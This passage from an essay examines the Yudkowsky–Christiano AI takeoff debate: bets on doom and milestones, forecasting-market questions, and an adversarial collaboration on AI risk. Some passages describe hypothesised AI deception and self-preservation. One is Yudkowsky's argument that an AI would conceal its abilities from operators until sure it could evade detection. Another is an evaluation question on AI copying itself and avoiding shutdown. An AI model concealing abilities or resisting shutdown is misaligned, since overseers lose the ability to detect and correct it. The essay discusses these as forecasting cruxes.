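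The borrower might also default. If Caplan thought Yudkowsky had a 90% chance of repaying him if the world survived, his break-even probability of survival at 2% interest would rise from 65% to 72%. One commenter thought the main uncertainty was whether both parties or their estates would remember the bet and bother to settle it. Another suspected that Yudkowsky's reliability as a borrower was linked to how strongly he believed in the danger. Someone who is sure the world will end has little reason to save for repayment.

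Yudkowsky warned against treating the bet as a firm forecast. In 2016 he had lost two bets of several thousand dollars each, one against AlphaGo, while Caplan kept winning, so he asked Caplan to bet on the world's survival, half-jokingly hoping to exploit Caplan's record. Because only $100 is at stake and Yudkowsky, the borrower, badly wants to lose, one can infer very little about either man's probabilities from the bet.

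In *Another End-of-the-World Bet*, Caplan reports a second deal on the same terms, with Greg Colbourn, who received $250 and will owe $500. Colbourn's loan began later but falls due on the same day, so he has less time before he must repay double. At 2% interest, the borrower on a six-year loan would break even if the probability of survival were 56%, so he would need to put the probability of doom at 44% or higher.

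Payment up front could work for Christiano's growth bet too. Suppose he had given Yudkowsky $100 in 2022, to be repaid only if the four years of fast growth arrived by 2045. Yudkowsky would have had the money before any sudden catastrophe. With a 25% chance of repayment and 2% annual interest over 23 years, Christiano would need about $630 back to break even. He would also have to trust Yudkowsky to pay it, perhaps two decades later.

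### Milestones that come before the end

Another solution is to bet on events that should happen while everyone is still alive. In April 2022 Barnett and Besiroglu, in *A concrete bet offer to those with short AGI timelines*, answered a post that gave more than a 30% chance to AI becoming extremely dangerous within three to seven years. Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu offered to bet up to $1,000 that no more than one of seven things would happen by a deadline:

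- AI scores above 80% on every subject in MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge.
- A laboratory trains one model with more than 10^30 operations, or on hardware worth $1 billion at cloud prices.
- AI scores above 90% on MATH, a set of competition problems, without a calculator.
- AI solves more than 80% of the competition-level problems in APPS, a programming test, with a single answer to each.
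- AI wins gold at the Mathematical Olympiad by Christiano's criteria.
- A robot reliably washes dishes and puts them away at roughly human speed.
- Tesla's self-driving system makes fewer than one major mistake per 100,000 miles.

They offered even odds for 1 January 2026. For 1 January 2030, their opponents had to risk $3 to win $1. Tomás B. took the first bet at $500 a side, and Nathan Helm-Burger took the second, staking $1,500 against $500.

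Critics objected most to the odds on the second bet. To expect a profit, an opponent had to be more than 75% confident that at least two milestones would be reached by 2030, but the post that Barnett and Besiroglu were answering had given a probability of only a little over 30% to a more extreme outcome. Even someone certain of winning would earn 33% over almost eight years, or less than 4% a year, on money that might be worthless by then. Barnett and Besiroglu did offer to split the bet into a series of two-year contracts, so that some of the money would have been paid earlier.

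Barnett conceded in March 2023 and Besiroglu in December 2023, so both bets were over long before the first deadline passed in January 2026. By late 2025, AI had passed the mathematics and benchmark milestones but had not met the two physical ones, the dishwashing robot and Tesla's driving record.

In retrospect, Barnett thought most of the milestones had been badly chosen. He estimated that about 80% of the MATH problems needed only routine calculation. The earlier top score of 6.9% had come from a version of GPT-2, a small, old model. Some incorrect programs could pass the APPS tests. Training compute had been doubling every six months, and continuing that trend would have met the second milestone. He therefore lost partly because he hadn't looked closely at the tests.

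Barnett chose benchmarks so that the bet could be paid, since people on both sides of the takeoff dispute expected AI to do well on them before any catastrophe. For the same reason, the result favoured neither side on takeoff. Barnett, who didn't believe in a fast takeoff, said losing had not changed his basic model, in which there is a huge gap between passing tests and reshaping the economy. His median date for AI that could score very highly on college exams had moved from about 2030 to 2025 over two years, and his date for AI that radically transforms human life from about 2070 to 2047.

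The physical milestones came closer to testing takeoff. The person whose post prompted the offer thought AI could FOOM through exceptional software engineering while still being poor at driving or handling dishes. Barnett would have been baffled if AI close to matching people in general ability still couldn't do those things. Five of the seven milestones didn't test this disagreement about what comes before dangerous AI.

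### Reputation and play money

People can also stake their reputations, as Christiano and Yudkowsky did when they scored the Olympiad bet in bits. This needs no escrow account, and even the $300,000 growth bet relies on reputation to make people pay. But as one critic of the 2022 offer pointed out, a forecaster earns credit, like money, only after the event. Christiano and Yudkowsky had looked for an outcome that Yudkowsky thought very unlikely, so that he could make a surprising prediction of his own, but they found no clean disagreement that would resolve before "the end of days".

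A bet can also rely on reputation instead of precise rules. In *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky*, Caplan agrees to pay Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, $5,000 if AI's effects on the world are dramatic enough by the end of 2044. Caplan judges whether any of the conditions has plausibly been met, one of which is a fourfold rise in world output. Karnofsky can win through either dramatic growth or disaster, so the bet tests whether AI matters a great deal rather than how abruptly it arrives.

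Betting with play money removes the financial risk, but traders still have to wait for the outcome. A trader on Manifold's Olympiad market pushed the price down from 58% to 40%, which he considered a bargain, but complained that his money would be locked up for years. The site's staff considered interest-free loans and side markets on what the price would be a few months later. A side market would let people profit from a change in opinion before the event, though it rewards predicting what other traders will do as much as predicting AI progress.

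This is less of a problem for near-term questions. Manifold's *Will Matthew and Tamay win their bet on longer AI timelines* at one point put their chance at 8%. Questions about survival are harder. Manifold's *If most of the economy becomes automated without us all dying* is a market on whether Yudkowsky would then admit he was wrong. All trades are cancelled if every human dies within two years of the automation, so the price can reflect only futures with survivors.

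### The Metaculus question

Metaculus' *Will there be a complete 4 year interval in which world output* (2018) turns Christiano's definition into a yes-or-no question with almost no change of wording. The question opened on 29 March 2018, closes to forecasts in January 2030, and is scheduled to resolve in January 2050.

In April 2022 the Metaculus community forecast for a slow takeoff was 69%, about four points lower than before the Yudkowsky–Christiano debate. The median response in a small survey from the same period also shifted toward Yudkowsky, from 5 to 7 on a scale from 1 (strongly Christiano) to 9 (strongly Yudkowsky). By October 2025 the Metaculus forecast had fallen to 57%, from 222 forecasters, and the question was still open. Christiano's probability of a slow takeoff had also fallen by the time he replied to *A "slow takeoff" might still look fast*.

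The related forecasts are hard to reconcile. Kiely (2020) asked in *Will there be a 4 year interval in which world output doubles* about any four-year doubling before 2050, and 92 forecasters gave it 43%. The main question's 57% would be too high if it had to resolve by 2050, because a slow takeoff requires such a doubling. The forecasters may be allowing for a later one, or assuming that the question won't count if output never doubles in a year. Metaculus' *Will a 8-year gross world product doubling complete before a 2-year doubling* (2022) stood at 61% with only 45 forecasters, although that test is usually harder to pass for an economy starting at 3% growth.

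Metaculus' *Will transformative AI come with a bang?*, an essay written for a forecasting contest, found a larger contradiction. Forecasters expected 15 years between AI that met a lenient definition of general AI and AI that met a stricter one. Yet they expected superintelligence, which was harder to reach than either, about 7 or 14 months after the first general AI, depending on the question.

The payout problem also affects forecasts made only for points. Clara thinks a slow takeoff has a 10% chance, but she can score only if someone survives to resolve the question. If the question resolves to "no" when output never doubles, she maximizes her expected score by forecasting 33%, the same figure her bets would imply. Metaculus points may be worth too little for many people to adjust their forecasts this way. But those who do will report a higher chance of slow takeoff than they believe,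 and the error will grow with the chance they assign to a sudden catastrophe.

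## Did defining and betting clarify the dispute or lose what each side cared about?

Christiano wanted bets partly because he was frustrated by Yudkowsky's claim that events such as AlphaGo had surprised people like Christiano. He thought this was nonsense and responded with a rule for when people can claim credit for predicting events.

### Who can claim the record?

In his published exchange with Yudkowsky, Christiano said that anyone who wants to claim that events proved them right must "say something in advance" about what they expect to happen. He accepted that his real disagreement with Yudkowsky might have no visible consequences until very late, but said that Yudkowsky should then not credit his own view with good predictions or blame the opposing view for bad ones. In the later session that Christiano and colleagues transcribed, Christiano called that outcome "fine and symmetrical".

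Advance bets guard against selective memory. Christiano wanted them because he didn't trust his own hindsight. He said he constantly noticed things that looked like evidence for Yudkowsky's view, such as papers reporting surprisingly large effects, but noticed even more that looked like evidence against it. Yudkowsky described the same problem, saying that each of them thought his own view fitted the present very well and that the other's would have done worse at predicting it.

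Yudkowsky largely accepted the rule and applied it to Christiano. He said it wasn't enough for Christiano to report afterwards that the language model GPT-3 hadn't surprised him. He thought Dario Amodei, who now runs Anthropic, deserved some credit for GPT-3 because he had clearly predicted it. Yudkowsky suggested that Christiano write down what he expected over the next five years, whether or not anyone bet against it.

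Christiano objected that you can't compare two views using only one person's forecasts. If he listed 20 unlikely events and two of them happened, he might learn that his probabilities were about right, but not whether Yudkowsky's would have been better. He wanted both of them to give probabilities.

Yudkowsky's claim to a good record also rested mainly on his debate with Hanson. He thought AI progress from 2015 to 2020 had departed from Hanson's expectations even more than he had predicted, and he counted that as his own error. But a likelihood ratio compares two particular views, so AlphaGo could favour Yudkowsky over Hanson without favouring him over Christiano, who said he found AlphaGo very unsurprising.

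People who expect smooth progress also have to name the curve beforehand. Yudkowsky predicted that after even the most abrupt takeoff, somebody would look back, find earlier systems that resembled the final one, and conclude that progress had been smooth. Christiano could already imagine that argument about AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's self-taught Go program. He would say the program wasn't really above the deep-learning trend if you extrapolated the trend backwards, and Yudkowsky would reply that nobody had been measuring the trend at the time.

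### Turner's complaint

Alex Turner, another alignment researcher, later complained that the dialogues had led to hardly any bets. He thought the Olympiad bet was weak and had little to do with the dispute. Turner had come to take Christiano much more seriously because Christiano was ready to bet, but he suspected that Yudkowsky's theories of AI didn't shape what Yudkowsky expected to see from month to month. Turner said he had once dropped one of his own theories immediately when an experiment seemed to contradict it, and had returned to it only when he found he had read the data backwards.

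A defender of Yudkowsky replied that this summary was unfair. Yudkowsky had spent many hours looking for bets, the defender said, though he was more interested in understanding Christiano's view. He had also been willing to bet against a whole portfolio of Christiano's predictions. Someone who thinks the future is hard to predict should expect a confident forecaster to get many things wrong, even without knowing which ones.

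Turner wasn't satisfied, because he said only Christiano would be committing himself, while Yudkowsky would judge the results against a private standard. Turner also wouldn't give credit for hours of effort, because anyone can look as if they are trying.

The portfolio was a good idea, and Yudkowsky could have answered Turner's objection by giving one number. If he had said, for example, that only 65% of the forecasts Christiano rated 80% likely would come true, either man could have lost. Yudkowsky never gave such a number and Christiano never wrote the list of forecasts, so they share the blame for having so little to score.

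### Is the destination easier to predict than the path?

Yudkowsky's defender gave a deeper reason for the lack of bets, which is that Yudkowsky claims to know roughly where AI is heading but not what will happen each year on the way. In the same way, someone can know from physics that people will one day be able to send a probe to the Moon, without knowing when they will do it or what rockets will be like in five years.

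It can be reasonable to predict an outcome without knowing the details, as when someone predicts that an ice cube will melt in a warm kitchen but not which corner will go first. But people could trust the Moon forecast because they had already tested the same physics on cannonballs and planets. Yudkowsky's forecast needs similar support, and recent events in AI can't provide it if he didn't expect them any more than his opponents did.

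Evidence can still bear on the view that the path is unpredictable. Christiano pointed out that someone who says "who knows, could be anything" should be a little surprised each time the boring thing happens. Suppose one forecaster gives a 60% chance that an AI product's income will grow smoothly, and 20% each to stagnation and a sudden jump. Another gives each outcome one chance in three. Smooth growth would favour the first forecaster by 1.8 to 1, and five independent cases of it by 19 to 1. A single jump or stagnation would favour the second by about 1.7 to 1.

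This works only if the second forecaster says how unpredictable the path is. Yudkowsky usually said that his view "permits but does not mandate" an outcome, a claim that can't be scored. But he conceded that he must be giving business as usual at least slightly less probability than Christiano was.

A more serious weakness of the Moon comparison is that takeoff is part of the path. The destination Yudkowsky predicts is an AI that escapes control and kills everyone. His claim that world output won't double over four years before that happens is about the path, and he called it "massively overdetermined". The claim is more like predicting that nobody will reach orbit before somebody reaches the Moon. He may have good reasons for it, but he can't defend it by saying that paths are hard to predict.

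Christiano's view was also somewhat hard to test, because he expected smooth progress mainly where a lot of money was at stake, and in 2021 he thought no deep-learning laboratory was close to paying for itself. Yudkowsky thought it was a shame that Christiano's view couldn't be falsified yet, because he believed the world might end before the laboratories made money. Christiano's view is much easier to test now that language models attract so much investment.

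### Locating the disagreement first

Yudkowsky worried that he and Christiano were trying to bet before they had worked out where they disagreed. They clearly had different pictures of the final days before superintelligence. He wanted to work backwards from those pictures, asking whether a given event would feel more like living in his world or Christiano's, and leave measurable bets for later. He also found it alien to care about GDP, and suspected that the talk about it obscured an important crux.

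Yudkowsky was probably right that GDP hides part of the disagreement. His colleague Rob Bensinger once listed what would have to happen for world output to double over four years before it doubled in one, and Yudkowsky endorsed the account. Somebody would have to build AI capable of doubling output that fast, and that AI must not lead to superintelligence within the four years. Businesses would have to use it across the economy, and regulators would have to let them. Two people who disagree about nearly everything that matters here could both give the four-year doubling a 10% chance, one because she expects superintelligence too soon and the other because he expects regulators to block the AI's widespread use.

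Scientists have had a similar problem in adversarial collaborations, in which people with rival theories design a test together. *The role of active inference in conscious awareness*, a paper from one such project, explains that every theory has to make a prediction about the test. In a young field, where the theories may be trying to explain different things, this requirement can lead researchers to choose tests that are peripheral to all of them. The Olympiad bet was similar, in that both sides could make a prediction about it but it was peripheral to both of their views.

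Working backwards did lead to the unfinished bet on innovations worth more than four times the computing power. The search for bets was useful even when it failed, because Christiano learned from it that Yudkowsky expected regulation to stop AI products from earning much. Still, Christiano thought betting would probably be less productive than digging into the arguments they disputed most, or just talking about what they expected over the next five years.

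The definitions and bets did little to address what Yudkowsky cared about most. He thought that even if dozens of competitors approached dangerous AI through many small, profitable improvements, as Christiano expected, everybody would still die. His main disagreement was therefore about whether people can control such AI at all, which no measure of growth or research speed can settle. Christiano lost less because he wanted to argue about the run-up to dangerous AI. When Yudkowsky mentioned being proved right six months before the end, Christiano said he cared a lot about those six months.

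### The dispute without its labels

The philosopher David Chalmers proposed a test for whether people are arguing only about words. They stop using the disputed word, then look for something they still disagree about that was part of the original argument. If they can't find anything, the dispute was probably verbal.

Clear definitions do resolve some of the takeoff dispute. Kokotajlo once gave a 70% chance to a hard takeoff in the intuitive sense but about 85% to a fast one by Christiano's output definition, without having changed his mind about AI. Christiano also agrees that AI will eventually improve explosively. Cotra said Christiano would even accept that AI will at some point cross a gap as large as the one between chimpanzees and humans within a day. Christiano and Yudkowsky disagree about what will happen before that.

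Plenty is left, though. None of the claims below uses "takeoff", "fast", "slow" or "discontinuous".

| Claim | Christiano | Yudkowsky | Closest proposed measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years before an AI can seize control, other AIs will be able to do nearly the same | Asserts | Denies | Tests for dangerous abilities |
| Nobody will spend $1 billion on the approach that leads to such an AI before others have spent $100 million on it | Asserts | Doubts | None |
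| In a crowded field, one new idea will rarely be worth more than four times the computing power | Asserts | Denies | The unfinished bet on innovations |
| AI will transform the economy before any AI can seize control | Asserts | Denies | World output, AI revenue |
| AI will take about a year to double the pace of AI research the first time | Asserts | Doubts that anyone can measure the pace | AI research speed-up |
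| A small change in design could let an AI generalize to almost every field | Rejects | Asserts | None |

The claim about the economy has the best data, but it is the one Yudkowsky found hardest to care about. The idea of a small change in design is much closer to his reasons for expecting FOOM. He thinks evolution made such a change between chimpanzees and humans, and that the AI that ends the world may be the first to reach this "real core of generality". Christiano called such ideas "bonkers" and said he would love to bet on them, but they didn't seem to lead to many predictions in advance that differed from his. When he asked whether graphs of AI performance would look distinctive as a system reached the core, Yudkowsky said they might not. The system might show no big jump on familiar tasks, and improve much faster on tasks few people were tracking.

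Tests for dangerous abilities come closest to checking the claim about earlier systems, but they may not settle it. Yudkowsky argued that an AI that could hide 95% of what it was doing from its operators would do nothing suspicious, because it wouldn't want to get caught, while an AI that was very certain it could hide everything would act. The ability to deceive could therefore improve steadily while behaviour changed all at once. Christiano could then be right that earlier systems had the ability, even if Yudkowsky was also right that nobody saw them use it. To find out, evaluators would have to get a system to show an ability it was trying to conceal.

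The claim about spending is also hard to check, because total spending on AI doesn't show whether anyone else is working on the approach that will matter. Yudkowsky thought Christiano was assuming that AI contains no "secrets", the investor Peter Thiel's term for valuable things that few people know. He said that when DeepMind built AlphaGo, companies were spending billions on better software, but no other team of about 15 people with a large company's computing power was trying to build anything like it.

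Christiano answered that leaps like AlphaGo happen when a large laboratory takes over a problem from individual programmers. He expected such leaps to stop once the industry had invested trillions, but said his view would move closer to Yudkowsky's if the world went from $100 billion in total spending on AI research to $1 trillion in a single year. Historians could work out afterwards how many people had been working on the winning approach. But to bet on this, someone would have to identify that approach in advance, and anyone who could do that would have more valuable uses for the knowledge.

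The dispute over new ideas is still partly about words. Yudkowsky thought AI needed at least one more big insight, and perhaps two to four, before it reached general human-level ability. His example of a big insight was learning how to train networks with many layers. Christiano thought that looked like an accumulation of small insights, though he granted that one could also call them big.

If they also drop the word "insight", they are left with a clearer question, which Christiano proposed: how much of AI's progress comes from unpredictable ideas or small groups, and how much from larger systems and routine work? He thought the answer mattered for forecasting the end, and people could at least try to estimate it for past years. This question seems to summarize the two men's disagreement much better than doubling times for world output do.

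### A larger search for cruxes

Perhaps Christiano and Yudkowsky failed because they were only two people, with strong opinions and little time. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a more systematic attempt. In April and May 2023, the institute brought together 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 skeptics, nine of them superforecasters. It asked them to find questions, mostly resolving by 2030, whose answers would change their minds about whether AI will cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. An existential catastrophe meant human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years.

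The median skeptic worked on the project for 80 hours and the median worried participant for 31. Every two weeks, each person had a call with someone from the other side, and the two tried to summarize each other's views. The project produced about 250 ideas for cruxes, according to *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, the full report by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues. Participants made forecasts on the most promising ones.

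| | Worried group | Skeptics |
|---|---|---|
| Median chance of catastrophe at the start | 25% | 0.10% |
| Median chance of catastrophe at the end | 20% | 0.12% |

The discussions contributed little even to this small convergence. Six of the worried participants lowered their forecasts, and three of the six cited how governments and the public were responding to AI.

The best question for bringing the sides together was whether METR or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Learning the answer would be expected to narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5, or by about 5%. Halving the gap would take 13 questions this good if they were entirely independent. They wouldn't be, so it would take more.

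The effect is this small partly because of arithmetic. Someone who gives catastrophe a 0.1% chance would be inconsistent to expect more than a 10% chance of ever raising that to 1%, because their forecast should then already be higher. Even good cruxes resolve little uncertainty. Suppose someone's forecast is 25%, and it would fall to 6% if an event with a 20% chance happened and rise to 30% if it didn't. Learning whether the event happens would resolve only about 5% of that person's uncertainty. For about half the worried participants, no question on the list did better.

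Questions about economic growth were especially poor at clarifying the dispute. Learning whether US growth would average 4% or more from 2023 to 2030 would not have changed the forecast of the median member of either group. Whether growth would exceed 15% in any year before 2070 was the most informative question for the worried group, but it hardly mattered to the skeptics. Participants also disagreed about whether growth could mean that AI had become powerful enough to be dangerous or that people had controlled it well enough to use it. One worried participant said a year of more than 15% growth would be somewhat reassuring, because very powerful AI would almost certainly exist and wouldn't have killed everyone yet.

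The study was small, the institute chose participants because they disagreed, and many forecasts took only ten minutes. The participants were debating catastrophe rather than takeoff, but one of the largest differences the study found was in effect about takeoff. Both groups gave about a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would outperform people at more than 95% of economically relevant cognitive work. But the worried group's median date for AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the skeptics' was 2450. Most skeptics seem to have expected centuries to pass between AI that can do nearly all cognitive work and AI that shapes the future more than humans do. Rosenberg and colleagues list the reason for that gap among the questions they still want to answer.

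These results also bear on Yudkowsky's advice to locate the disagreement first. In 2021 he complained that he had little luck guessing what Christiano would say. The institute's participants could summarize each other's arguments well and identified several sources of disagreement, including how far to trust long theoretical arguments. They still found no near-term question that would bring them much closer. For each group, the most informative question resolving by 2030 was whether experts like themselves would change their minds.

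Researchers in other fields report changing their minds somewhat more often. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% of scholars who had taken part in adversarial collaborations said that they or their opponents had changed their beliefs, 24% said nobody had, and 41% said it was complicated. Some in the last group said they had learned when their own intuition held and when their opponent's did. But those scholars could run their experiments and see the results, whereas most of the institute's questions won't resolve until 2030.
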